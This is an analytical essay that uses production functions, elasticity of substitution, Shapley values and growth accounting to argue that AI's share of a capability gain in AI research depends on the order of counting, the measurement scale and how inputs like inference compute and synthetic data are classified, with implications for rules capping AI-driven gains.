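# Why AI's share of a capability gain has no unique value when research inputs are complements

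## The question and the terms needed to ask it

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. The models write code, filter training data and grade other models' answers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with staff from the leading companies, found that each generation of models takes over more tasks that used to need a person. The same companies also hire more researchers, buy more chips and gather better data. So when a new model is much better than the last, several things have changed at once, which raises the question of how much of the improvement came from the AI help.

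Rule-makers have a practical reason to ask how much of a capability gain came from AI. Toner and colleagues worry that as AI does more of the research, people will understand less about how new models are made and have less time to react to them. Banning AI help would be drastic, since the leading companies all rely on it. A milder rule could permit AI-assisted research but cap the size of the gains that come from it, and whoever enforces that rule would need a number for AI's share.

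AI's share of a capability gain is hard to determine, and better measurement removes only some of the difficulty. A capability gain is an improvement, between two dates, in some stated measure of AI ability or in the pace of research progress. AI help, researchers, computing power and data all contribute to the gain, and they make each other more productive, so there is no single correct way to divide it among them.

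### Four inputs, and three kinds of compute

Toner and colleagues divide human researchers into two rough types, with plenty of overlap. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs for crashes, fix bugs and collect datasets.

AI assistance does some of these jobs too. At the time of the July 2025 workshop, it was most useful for the engineers' jobs. One successful researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks the models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Uplift, a standard measure of this kind of help, is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's effective output. With an uplift of 4, one researcher does the work of four unaided researchers.

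Data is what a model learns from: text, images, worked problems, and simulated environments where it can practise a task and get a score.

Computing power, or compute, has at least three uses in AI development. Training compute goes into the final run that produces the model a company releases. Experimental compute goes into the trial runs that show which ideas are worth including in that final run. Inference compute runs trained models, including those that help with research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the three separately because a shortage of any one could hold back progress by itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "compute" only for the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and warns that he therefore can't use his model to determine whether a shortage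 of the other two kinds would stop an acceleration.

The final training run, which is what most people have in mind, accounts for the smaller part of research and development compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. The error bars are wide, but in all three cases most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data generation and unreleased models.

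Anyone trying to credit a gain to its causes needs to count the compute used in experiments as well as in the final training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, but the research group Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more in total once experiments are included. Someone who looked only at final runs would conclude that compute had fallen between the two models, and would credit its contribution to something else, quite possibly AI help.

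Inference compute raises a different classification problem, because a trained model needs chips to run. In July 2026 OpenAI reported, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That is growth in both compute and AI assistance, but an accounting has to assign it to one category. The simplest choice is to count the compute that runs AI helpers as part of AI assistance, and the worked example below does that. AI assistance also overlaps with data, because AI can generate training data. An employee at one of the workshop companies described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

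### Shoes, butter and the pace of research

A production function is a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. For example, the number of pairs of shoes equals the number of left shoes or the number of right shoes, whichever is smaller. For someone who can't taste the difference between butter and margarine, the amount of spread equals the grams of butter plus the grams of margarine.

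An input's marginal contribution is the gain in output from adding a bit more of that input while holding the others fixed. In a spread made of butter and margarine, another 100 grams of margarine adds 100 grams of spread, however much butter there is. Another left shoe adds a whole pair if there is a spare right shoe and otherwise adds nothing, so its contribution can't be determined without knowing how many right shoes there are. Economists call the spread separable, meaning that the total is a sum of parts that each depend on one input alone.

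The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a developer raises its ratio of compute to researchers to get the same progress for the least money. For left and right shoes σ is 0, because people need one of each whatever the prices. For our eater who is indifferent between two spreads σ is infinite, because he buys only the cheaper one, however small the price difference.

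Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, to show how odd the infinite case looks in research. If researchers were perfect substitutes who differed only in how much they produce, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which hardly anyone believes.

Research presumably sits somewhere between the shoes and the spread, and economists have a standard formula for the territory in between. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort F as

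F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is the compute available for research, L is the labour (human, or human plus AI) and γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute counts. When σ equals 1 the formula turns into a simple product, F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose a hypothetical developer has σ = 1 and γ = 1/2, so its pace of research is the square root of the product of compute and labour. At the first date, both inputs equal 1, so the pace is 1. By the second date, AI assistance has given the staff an uplift of 4 and experimental compute has grown to 9 times its initial level, while headcount and data haven't changed. The pace is now √(4 × 9) = 6, a gain of 5.

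(An uplift of 4 is roughly what Anthropic's own staff reported in a survey about the model Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but it will do for an example.)

How much the AI assistance adds depends on whether it arrives before or after compute grows. If it arrives before, the pace goes from 1 to 2, so it adds 1. If it arrives after, the pace goes from 3 to 6, so it adds 3. The models, the staff and the uplift are the same in both cases.

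### Two meanings of "complement"

Economists use the word "complements" in two senses. In the broad sense, inputs are complements when having more of one raises the gain from adding another. In the narrow sense, they are complements when σ is below 1, which under the standard formula is the range where output hits a ceiling if one input keeps growing and the other doesn't. In our example, compute and AI assistance are complements in the broad sense, since AI's contribution tripled, but not in the narrow sense, since the developer's σ is exactly 1.

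This doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. As long as doubling both inputs doubles the output, the rate at which extra compute raises the marginal contribution of labour equals the product of the two marginal contributions divided by the product of output and σ. A larger σ makes this effect smaller, but it disappears only when σ is infinite, which means the inputs are perfect substitutes, like butter and margarine.

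Parallel teams often duplicate each other's work, so doubling every input less than doubles progress. If AI help and compute also substitute easily for each other, extra compute can leave what AI help adds unchanged or even reduce it. The two would then no longer be complements in the broad sense, but AI's share would still rarely have a unique value, because what AI help adds would still depend on the amount of compute.

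The narrow sense gets most of the attention in the literature because researchers there mostly want to know whether AI progress could become explosive. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits what additional AI labour can achieve. There is then no explosion on a fixed stock of chips unless new ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible. Their two estimates fell on opposite sides of 1, which is a real problem for forecasters. It is much less of a problem for someone dividing up a gain that has already happened, because that is difficult whether σ is above or below 1, though a low σ makes it harder. From here on, "complements" has the broad meaning, and "strong complements" means inputs with a σ well below 1.

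### Work done, progress lost, credit deserved

A rule-maker who writes "gains due to AI assistance" could mean how much of the work AI did, how much of the progress would have been lost without it, or what share of the gain to credit to AI. People often switch between these questions, even though the answers can be very different.

Companies publish the most about work done, because they can read it off their own records. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, "leads" is the second-highest level on a six-level scale, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below it, where the AI does large chunks under close direction. The company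 put the measure together from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

The 26% should not be read as a share of Anthropic's progress. Some work is more valuable than other work, and some only creates a queue at a later step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* recounts that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes twice as fast, and no further improvement in AI's coding can make it faster.

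Cunningham and colleagues note that research output tends to rise by less than the uplift on human tasks, because labour is only part of what research needs. If the made-up developer's compute stays at its old level, an uplift of 4 only doubles the pace.

The mismatch can also go the other way, when a model does almost none of the work but a great deal would be lost without it. For example, a model might spend ten minutes finding the one bug that would have ruined a training run costing millions.

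No company can look up in its records how much of a capability gain would have been lost without AI, because the answer depends on a world that didn't happen. Estimating it takes an experiment or a model of the research process. The evidence is thin. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and one of his co-authors on another paper single out the effect of better models on the speed of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the whole feedback loop.

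Whether AI deserves credit for a gain is a different kind of question from how much would have been lost without it. Among the signs of automation worth tracking, Toner and colleagues list the fraction of improvements "for which AI would deserve first authorship". This is a sensible question to ask a research team, and the team could probably answer it, but the answer would depend on the field's customs about authorship. A scientist can deserve first authorship of a paper that a rival would have published a month later, even though very little would have been lost without her.

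More data about the research process would help a lot in estimating what would be lost without a given input, but it can't settle how much credit each input deserves. Suppose our developer knew its research pace under every combination: 1 with neither improvement, 2 with AI assistance alone, 3 with extra compute alone, and 6 with both. The total gain is 5, of which AI assistance alone accounts for 1 and compute alone for 2. The remaining 2 units are an interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both inputs change together. The developer could credit those units to the AI, credit them to the compute, or divide them by a formula such as the Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could have arrived. It would have to choose among these methods even though it knows its production function completely.

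## Why the order of counting changes AI's share

The square-root example has convenient numbers, but not very realistic ones. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, supplies better ones in a July 2026 note about how much coding agents speed up Anthropic's staff. He uses a formula that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

pace = (effective labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

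Effective labour is the staff multiplied by their uplift, and compute here means experimental compute. Kwa considers a case in which uplift reaches 3.52, the level at which AI help alone would double the pace of research, while compute grows 8-fold over two years. Research would then go 5.1 times as fast. He wants to know how alarming that is and doesn't divide up the gain, so the shares below are this report's own calculations from his inputs.

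The exponents add up to 1 because research would presumably go X times faster if every employee worked X times faster and experimental compute also grew X-fold, a thought experiment from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. How to divide the 1 between labour and compute is much less certain. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, but he also finds 0.7 and 0.3, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. He has most confidence in this kind of formula for increases of less than 30-fold, which covers Kwa's numbers. An older post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, offers the square root of the labour multiplier, an exponent of 0.5, as a reasonable starting guess.

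### Twenty-four per cent or sixty-two

Set effective labour and compute both to 1 at the first date, so that the pace is also 1. By the second date there are four paces to know about (the decimals come from unrounded figures):

- with neither improvement, 1
- with AI assistance alone, 3.52^0.55 = 2.00
- with extra compute alone, 8^0.45 = 2.55
- with both, 3.52^0.55 × 8^0.45 = 5.09

The total gain is 4.09. If AI assistance arrives before the compute, it raises the pace from 1 to 2.00, a first-in contribution of 1.00, or 24% of the gain. If it arrives after the compute, it raises the pace from 2.55 to 5.09, a last-in contribution of 2.54, or 62% of the gain. The remainder is compute's share, which is 76% in the first case and 38% in the second.

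Better knowledge of the exponents would help, but it would not remove the gap between the two orders. With exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, AI's share is 40% if it is counted first and 75% if it is counted last. With 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute, it is 9% or 37%. The exponents matter a lot, but even if they were known exactly, the two orders would still differ by 29 to 38 percentage points across the three cases.

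AI's share is still 24% or 62% when the final training run is included, as long as training runs keep growing at their old rate. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to bigger training runs, so he calculates the overall pace of AI progress by multiplying the pace of research by 2/3 and adding 1/3. This shrinks AI's contribution and the total gain by the same factor.

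### What happens when inputs are harder to replace

Kwa's formula has σ equal to 1, and nobody knows whether that is right. We can see how much σ matters by changing it and holding everything else fixed, but this takes a little care because the weights in the standard formula mean different things at different values of σ.

Suppose a developer chose a unit that made its starting compute 100, but still used the weights 0.55 and 0.45 in the formula. Then 1% more labour would raise the pace by 0.99% at σ = 0.5, but by only 0.11% at σ = 2. The comparison would be silly, because most of the difference comes from the choice of unit.

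Economists avoid the problem by normalising, which means measuring every input relative to its level at some baseline. *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth* (2025) credits the idea to de La Grandville in 1989 and to Klump and de La Grandville in 2000, who wanted to compare two economies that differed only in σ. *Factor-Biased Efficiency Gains from Exporting* (2024) explains that normalising also allows the weights to be read as shares of spending at the baseline.

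Kwa's example needs no further adjustment, since both inputs already start at 1. Writing L for effective labour and K for compute, the formula that Whitfill and Wu use becomes

pace = [0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At the first date, 1% more labour now raises the pace by 0.55% whatever σ is. With L = 3.52 and K = 8 at the second date, the results are:

| σ | Pace with AI alone | Pace with compute alone | Pace with both | AI's share, first-in | AI's share, last-in |
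|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2.39 | 4.15 | 5.54 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.32 | 5.31 | 28% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.55 | 5.09 | 24% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 4.71 | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.52 | 0% | 100% |

The row for σ = 0.5 is easy to check by hand. In that row ρ is −1, so the pace is 1/(0.55/L + 0.45/K). The pace is 1/(0.15625 + 0.45) = 1.65 with AI alone, 1/(0.55 + 0.05625) = 1.65 with compute alone, and 1/(0.15625 + 0.05625) = 4.71 with both. AI therefore contributes 0.65 of the total gain of 3.71 if it is counted first, and 3.06 if it is counted last.

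Only with perfect substitutes does the order make no difference. As σ falls, AI's first-in share shrinks and its last-in share grows.

Both movements occur because a shortage of compute puts a ceiling on what AI help can add when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, even infinite uplift could not raise the pace above 1/0.45 = 2.22 if compute stayed at its old level. Eight times the compute lifts that ceiling to 17.8, so the same AI help can raise the pace much more. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives similar ceilings for other values. For example, with equal weights and σ at about 0.7, research labour alone could never make software progress more than about 6 times as fast as today.

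At σ = 0, the pace is the smaller of L and K. Neither AI help nor compute adds anything alone, so whichever is counted last gets credit for the whole gain.

John Stuart Mill made an early version of this point in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He argued that if labour and nature are both indispensable, asking how much each contributed is like asking "which half of a pair of scissors has most to do" in cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to making thirty. He thought some writers were confused when they claimed that nature does more of the work in farming than in manufacturing.

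The scissors are the case of σ = 0, while five times six is a product, as in Kwa's formula. Mill's argument seems right about both if the question is who produced the whole output. But the question about a capability gain is narrower. The developer already had staff and chips before the improvements came, so one can sensibly ask what each improvement added. At σ = 1, AI help with the old compute adds exactly 1.00 to the pace. That number is meaningful, but 2.54 is an equally good answer.

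### The interaction

The gap between the two answers has a simple formula. Call the four paces N (neither improvement), A (AI alone), C (compute alone) and B (both). Then

AI's first-in contribution = A − N

AI's last-in contribution = B − C

interaction = B − A − C + N

With two inputs, subtracting AI's first-in contribution from its last-in contribution gives (B − C) − (A − N) = B − A − C + N, which is the interaction. So the two contributions are equal if and only if the interaction is zero.

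In Kwa's example, the interaction is 5.093 − 1.998 − 2.549 + 1 = 1.546, or 38% of the gain. Compute's contribution also grows by this amount when it is counted last instead of first, since (B − A) − (C − N) is the same interaction. Whichever input is counted last is therefore credited with the whole interaction. Crediting both inputs with their last-in contributions counts the interaction twice, so the two contributions add up to more than 100% of the gain.

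AI help, human researchers, compute and data can be added in 24 orders, and eight combinations of the other three inputs, including none of them, can be in place before AI is added. If AI adds the same amount to all eight, its contribution is the same in every order. If it adds different amounts to two of them, its contribution in an order where it comes right after one combination differs from its contribution in an order where it comes right after the other. So the order doesn't matter to AI's contribution only if AI doesn't interact with any combination of the other inputs.

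For some purposes a rule-maker would want more than that. She would want the interaction to be zero for improvements of any size, so that she doesn't have to check again every year. Setting it to zero for every L and K gives

pace(L, K) = pace(L, 1) + pace(1, K) − 1

AI's share is the same in every order of counting only if the pace of research is a sum of separate contributions from each input, just as the total amount of spread is the sum of the butter and the margarine. In the standard formula, this happens only when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is infinite.

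The same problem arises outside AI. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) divides the growth of industrial output among capital, labour, energy and the technologies that make each of them more productive. According to its appendix, a factor's marginal contribution depends on the order in which one fixes the factors at their starting levels. Six factors have 720 possible orders, so the paper uses the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over all of them.

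### Why small changes are easy to split

Economists nonetheless divide up growth all the time. They can do this because the interaction nearly vanishes when the changes are small.

If effective labour and compute each grow by 1%, the pace in Kwa's formula also rises by 1%. AI's share of that gain is 54.9% if AI is counted first and 55.1% if it is counted last. The difference is small because the interaction is the product of the two separate gains, about 0.55% times 0.45%. If both changes were ten times smaller, the total gain would be about ten times smaller, but the interaction would be about a hundred times smaller.

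For small changes, then, one can write

growth of pace = 0.55 × growth of labour + 0.45 × growth of compute

Each weight is an input's elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. (This is different from σ, the elasticity of substitution.) The formula holds for small changes in any smooth production function, though the weights generally depend on the developer's starting input levels.

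By Euler's theorem, the weights add up to 1 if doubling all inputs doubles output. In that case, multiplying each input by its marginal contribution per unit and adding the results gives exactly the output. Dividing each term by output gives that input's elasticity, which is its weight. So if labour and compute both grow by 1%, their weighted contributions account for the full 1% rise in the pace.

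Nobody can look up an elasticity directly, but Cunningham and colleagues show how a company can work it out from its spending. Suppose a developer wants a given amount of research effort for the least money. If the last dollar it spent on chips bought more progress than the last dollar it spent on staff, it would move money from staff to chips until the last dollar spent on every input bought the same progress. At that point an input's marginal contribution is proportional to its price, so its elasticity is proportional to the spending on it. Since the elasticities and the spending shares each add up to 1, each input's elasticity must equal its share of spending. If the developer spends 45% of its research budget on compute, its compute elasticity is 0.45.

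Parallel teams duplicate work, so actual research may not meet the theorem's conditions. Cunningham and colleagues apply the theorem to "research effort", an index they define, and account for any diminishing returns in a later step, where effort turns into better algorithms.

This is growth accounting, which Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, calls the main quantitative tool for understanding how incomes have grown over the past two centuries. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI research by weighting the growth of human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute by the share of spending on each. They take headcount and experimental compute to have roughly tripled each year, and assume that inference compute has so far had a small weight. Research effort then also roughly tripled each year, whatever the balance between staff and experimental compute, because an average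 of two equal numbers doesn't depend on the weights. Working out how much of the growth came from each input does require the weights, which nobody outside the companies knows, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data at all for inference compute.

AI help also varies in both quantity and quality in these accounts, because a developer can run more copies of a model or switch to a better one. Cunningham and colleagues measure quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of a model's general ability. Older estimates of the trade-off between quantity and quality imply that one more point on the index is worth about 16% to 35% more inference compute. If inference made up a tenth of research spending, a one-point improvement would raise research effort by about 1.5% to 3%.

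The method also assumes that companies spend well. If a company overestimates the value of chips, it will buy too many, and its spending shares will reflect its beliefs about the elasticities rather than their true values. Cunningham and colleagues think the shares are still informative. That seems fair for a mature industry, but a company whose AI tools improve every few months has had little time to learn what they are worth.

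### Why large changes are not

Internal coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months, more than doubling every month on average, so AI help hasn't been growing by 1% at a time.

In Kwa's example, applying the starting weights to the whole change gives growth of 454% (labour's 252% times 0.55, plus compute's 700% times 0.45), but the pace grows by 409%. The higher figure would be correct if the inputs were perfect substitutes, in which case the final pace would be 5.54 and AI's share 31%, as in the top row of the table. So anyone who uses starting weights for a large change implicitly assumes that inputs never make each other more productive.

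The obvious fix is to divide the change into many small steps, update the weights at each step and add up the results. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) does something like this to explain why output per worker is higher at one percentile of the distribution than at another. It breaks down the difference for each tiny move between percentiles, then adds up the results. For the developer, the same method would add up contributions to percentage growth month by month.

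The result then depends on the order in which the AI help and the chips are added between the two dates. When σ is 0.5, labour's elasticity starts at 0.55. If the AI help comes first, labour becomes abundant relative to compute, and its elasticity falls to 0.26 before the chips arrive. If the chips come first, labour becomes the bottleneck, and its elasticity rises to 0.91 before the AI help arrives. Either way, it ends at 0.74. In an older post, Greenblatt expects something similar when he compares the compute bottleneck to tax brackets, with each further doubling of labour losing more to the bottleneck than the last.

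The weights differ along the way, so AI's share of the growth differs too. Adding up the small steps attributes 32% of the growth to AI if all the AI help comes first, 68% if all the chips come first, and 53% if both grow at steady rates throughout. All three histories have the same start and end, and therefore the same total growth.

National statisticians know this problem from measuring GDP. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) describes the circularity test, which requires a chained index to return to its starting value if the economy does, and notes that the chained indexes most agencies use depend on the path the economy took. *Violation of Invariance of Measurement for GDP Growth Rate and its Consequences* (2015) compares the condition for avoiding path dependence to the physics of a conservative force, such as gravity. Lifting a box onto a shelf takes the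 same work against gravity by any route, whereas dragging it across a carpet takes more work against friction if the route is longer. AI's contribution to research also depends on the path, except when labour's elasticity depends only on the amount of labour, as it does when σ is 1.

If each developer calculates AI's share from its actual history, two developers with the same staff, models and chips at both dates can report different shares. Suppose one adopted its AI tools early and got its chips late, and the other did the reverse. At σ = 0.5, the first would report an AI share of 32% and the second 68%. Using the actual history is a reasonable approach, since each developer has only one, and it does give a single number. But a cap on AI's share would then penalize the second developer for the timing of its chip deliveries.

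### Measuring the gain on another scale

An economist might object that AI's share depends on the order of counting only because we subtract one pace from another. In Kwa's example, AI help doubles the pace whether it comes before or after the compute, and compute multiplies it by 2.55 in either order. On this view, the interaction appears only because we add contributions that multiply.

Logarithms fix this, since they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the pace rises by 0.692 because of AI and by 0.936 because of compute, for a total of 1.628. The interaction is zero on this scale, so AI's share is 0.692/1.628 = 42.5% in either order.

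Logarithms don't give a unique split in Mill's example of the field, because the shares depend on the unit of length. If the field is five by six metres, the logarithm of six is about 53% of the logarithm of thirty, so the longer side contributes slightly more than the shorter one. In centimetres the same field is 500 by 600, and the longer side contributes only 51%. The developer doesn't have this problem, because an 8-fold increase in compute is an 8-fold increase in any units.

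The economist's reply also works when σ isn't 1. In the standard formula, pace^ρ equals 0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × K^ρ, the sum of a labour term and a compute term. So for any σ above 0, the interaction disappears on some scale.

When σ is 0.5, that scale is 1 divided by the pace, which is the time it takes to make a fixed amount of progress. Amdahl's law also describes this case, in which a project's steps come one after another. For example, a 12-month project might consist of 6.6 months of staff work followed by 5.4 months of waiting for experiments. An uplift of 3.52 cuts the work to 1.875 months, and eight times the compute cuts the waiting to 0.675 months. Each saves 4.725 months, so AI gets exactly 50% of the credit, whichever improvement came first.

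Apart from trivial changes such as doubling all the numbers, only one scale removes the interaction for every possible amount of labour and compute, so the choice of scale isn't arbitrary. This is the best argument that AI's share has a unique value.

But the scale that works depends on σ, and so does the share it gives:

| σ | Scale without an interaction | AI's share on that scale |
|---|---|---|
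| infinite | the pace itself | 31% |
| 2 | square root of the pace | 37% |
| 1 | logarithm of the pace | 42.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 divided by the pace | 50% |
| 0 | none | none |

Using the wrong row brings the interaction back. If σ is really 0.5, taking logarithms gives AI 32% of the gain when it is counted first and 68% when it is counted last. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fell on opposite sides of 1, so no one can be confident about which row applies. If σ is 0, as with scissors, no rescaling removes the interaction. The pace is 1 with neither improvement, with AI alone, and with compute alone. These three numbers stay equal on any scale, so the whole gain is still an interaction.

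Real research may not have a suitable scale even when σ is above 0. In one of Kwa's models, code and other research work combine with σ equal to 1, but the code consists of low-stakes and high-stakes code, which combine with σ equal to 0.5. Taking logarithms separates code from the other work but doesn't separate low-stakes from high-stakes code. Taking the reciprocal doesn't separate all three parts either. A developer with four inputs would have the same problem if some pairs of inputs were easier to substitute than others.

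Even if σ is known to be exactly 1, a rule-maker would still have to explain why she should measure progress in logarithms. Their advantage is a tidy division, which is not obviously what she cares about. If she cares about how much progress happens in a year, the natural measure is the pace. If she cares about how many months people have to prepare for the next model, it is the time per unit of progress.

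Measuring the increase in pace and measuring the time saved give very different shares for AI, even if everyone agrees that AI came first. In Kwa's example, AI help doubles the pace and the compute then raises it to 5.09 times the original, so AI accounts for 24% of the increase. For a project that used to take 12 months, the same AI help cuts the time to 6 months and the compute then cuts it to 2.4, so AI accounts for 6 of the 9.6 months saved, or 62%.

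## Listing the inputs and measuring the AI help

Kwa's example has two inputs, effective labour and experimental compute, and all the AI help is counted in effective labour. A real developer has to draw up its own list of inputs, and some items belong under more than one input.

### Chips that run AI researchers

An AI researcher is a trained model running on chips. Cunningham and colleagues write the effective number of AI researchers as

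N = K × C^γ

where K is the inference compute available for research, C is the model's capability, and γ sets how much a better model is worth relative to more copies of the same one. Doubling K doubles N, because the developer can run twice as many copies. C is e (about 2.718) raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and older estimates imply a γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.3.

Suppose a developer runs the same model on ten times as much inference compute, so N rises tenfold. Ten times as much AI labour is now at work, but the developer only added chips. The formula doesn't determine whether this counts as AI help or compute, because N is a product in which a better model makes every chip more useful and chips do no research without a model.

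The choice of label matters a lot. To get the same tenfold rise from a better model, the developer would need a model that scores about 8 to 15 points higher on the index (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by γ). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Ten times the inference compute is therefore equivalent to between half and nearly all of the progress between those two models.

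In Kwa's example, AI help multiplies effective labour by 3.52. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better models account for a factor of 1.6 and extra inference compute for a factor of 2.2, which multiply to 3.52. If the developer classes inference under AI, AI's share of the gain is 24% when AI comes first and 62% when it comes last, as before. If the developer classes inference under compute, only the factor of 1.6 belongs to AI. The better models alone raise the pace from 1 to 1.29, which is 7% of the gain. Added last, they raise it from 3.93 to 5.09, which is 28%. Nothing about the developer has changed except the heading under which it lists some of its chips. (Splitting or merging inputs can also change their Shapley values.)

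Counting inference as AI help is the simplest choice and probably also the better one, at least for a rule-maker who worries about how much research happens without people. That worry applies equally whether the extra AI researchers come from a better model or from more chips. Pooling all compute would also hide important shifts toward AI. If a developer moves a thousand chips from experiments to coding agents, its research depends more on AI even though its total compute stays the same.

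The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold, which may have been a shift of this kind. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. If it rose from 0.01% to 1%, the agents took almost no compute away from experiments, but if it rose from 0.5% to 50%, they ended up using half of all the research compute.

### Data that models write and filter

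Suppose a developer asks last year's model to write a million maths problems with solutions. The developer keeps the 200,000 problems for which the model gets the same answer when it solves them again, and trains a new model on those. The new model is better at maths. The developer could credit the improvement to the new dataset, the AI that wrote and checked the problems, the chips that ran the AI, or the researcher who thought of the scheme. Last year's model also learned its maths largely from textbooks that people wrote.

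Filtering is even harder to classify. When a model removes junk web pages from a dataset, people wrote everything that remains, but the AI's selection made the dataset better than the last one.

Such cases are becoming more common. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as increasingly important to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering the text for a model's initial training gives a one-time boost. They think developers can expand the data for later training more easily, and that AI systems could help design the practice environments that supply it.

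Many accounts of AI progress don't list data as a separate input. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the rise in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. If better data caused some of that rise, they attribute it to algorithms by mistake. Chan and colleagues see the same problem in measures of how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a given score, which can't separate better algorithms from better data. The mistake could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. They also found hardly any estimates of what the companies spend on data.

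### Chips that earlier models paid for

AI also contributes to progress by making money. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop, which for a single company works roughly like this:

1. The developer releases a better model.
2. Customers pay more for it, and investors who expect further sales put up more money.
3. The developer spends the money on chips and data.
4. Extra training compute and data make the next model better directly. Extra experimental and inference compute help researchers find better algorithms, which also make it better.
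5. The next model earns more than the last one, and the loop starts again.

Companies already fund some of their growth this way, though outside investors still pay for most of it. The second step therefore depends more on what people expect AI to earn than on what it earns now.

In principle, more training compute and data could keep the loop going without better algorithms. A model could then speed up AI progress without doing any research. For example, the fees customers pay a model to answer their tax questions could buy the chips for its successor.

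Someone who splits a gain at a single date counts all the chips as compute and none as AI's contribution, even if money that AI products attracted paid for some of them. In Kwa's example, compute increases 8-fold. Suppose it would only have doubled without that money. Taking away the AI assistance but keeping all the chips removes 62% of the gain. Also taking away the chips bought with that money leaves a pace of 2^0.45 = 1.37, which removes 91% of the gain.

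If AI gets credit for the chips bought with an AI company's revenue, it's hard to know where to stop. That revenue also pays the company's researchers, so their work would count as AI's contribution too, and AI would soon get credit for nearly everything. Going back further would shift the credit to people, because they built the early models that earned the first revenue.

A rule-maker has to decide how far back to trace AI's contributions, and the purpose of the rule can help her decide. If she worries that people will understand less about how new models are made, she can leave out financing, since it doesn't matter who paid for the chips. But she has reason to count AI-generated data, because a developer whose models design their own training problems may well understand the results less. The length of time being measured also helps a little. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic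 loops to be slower than the research loop, so financing should matter less to a gain over six months than to one over five years.

### What the companies report

Developers publish several numbers about AI's part in their work. The best known is the share of code that AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave a figure of 50% of new code on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025.

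The two figures measure different things. Google's covers the company's new code, most of which presumably has little to do with training models. Anthropic's own figures also differ in what they count. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production. The 80% covers only merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the company says its tracing has gaps. The remaining lines also include some that other software generated automatically.

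A rough calculation suggests that some of the code not traced to Claude is probably machine-written too. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If up to 20% of that code can't be traced to Claude, each engineer merges up to 1.6 times as much untraced code per day as they merged in total per day in 2024. Engineers seem unlikely to type more by hand now than they did before they had coding agents.

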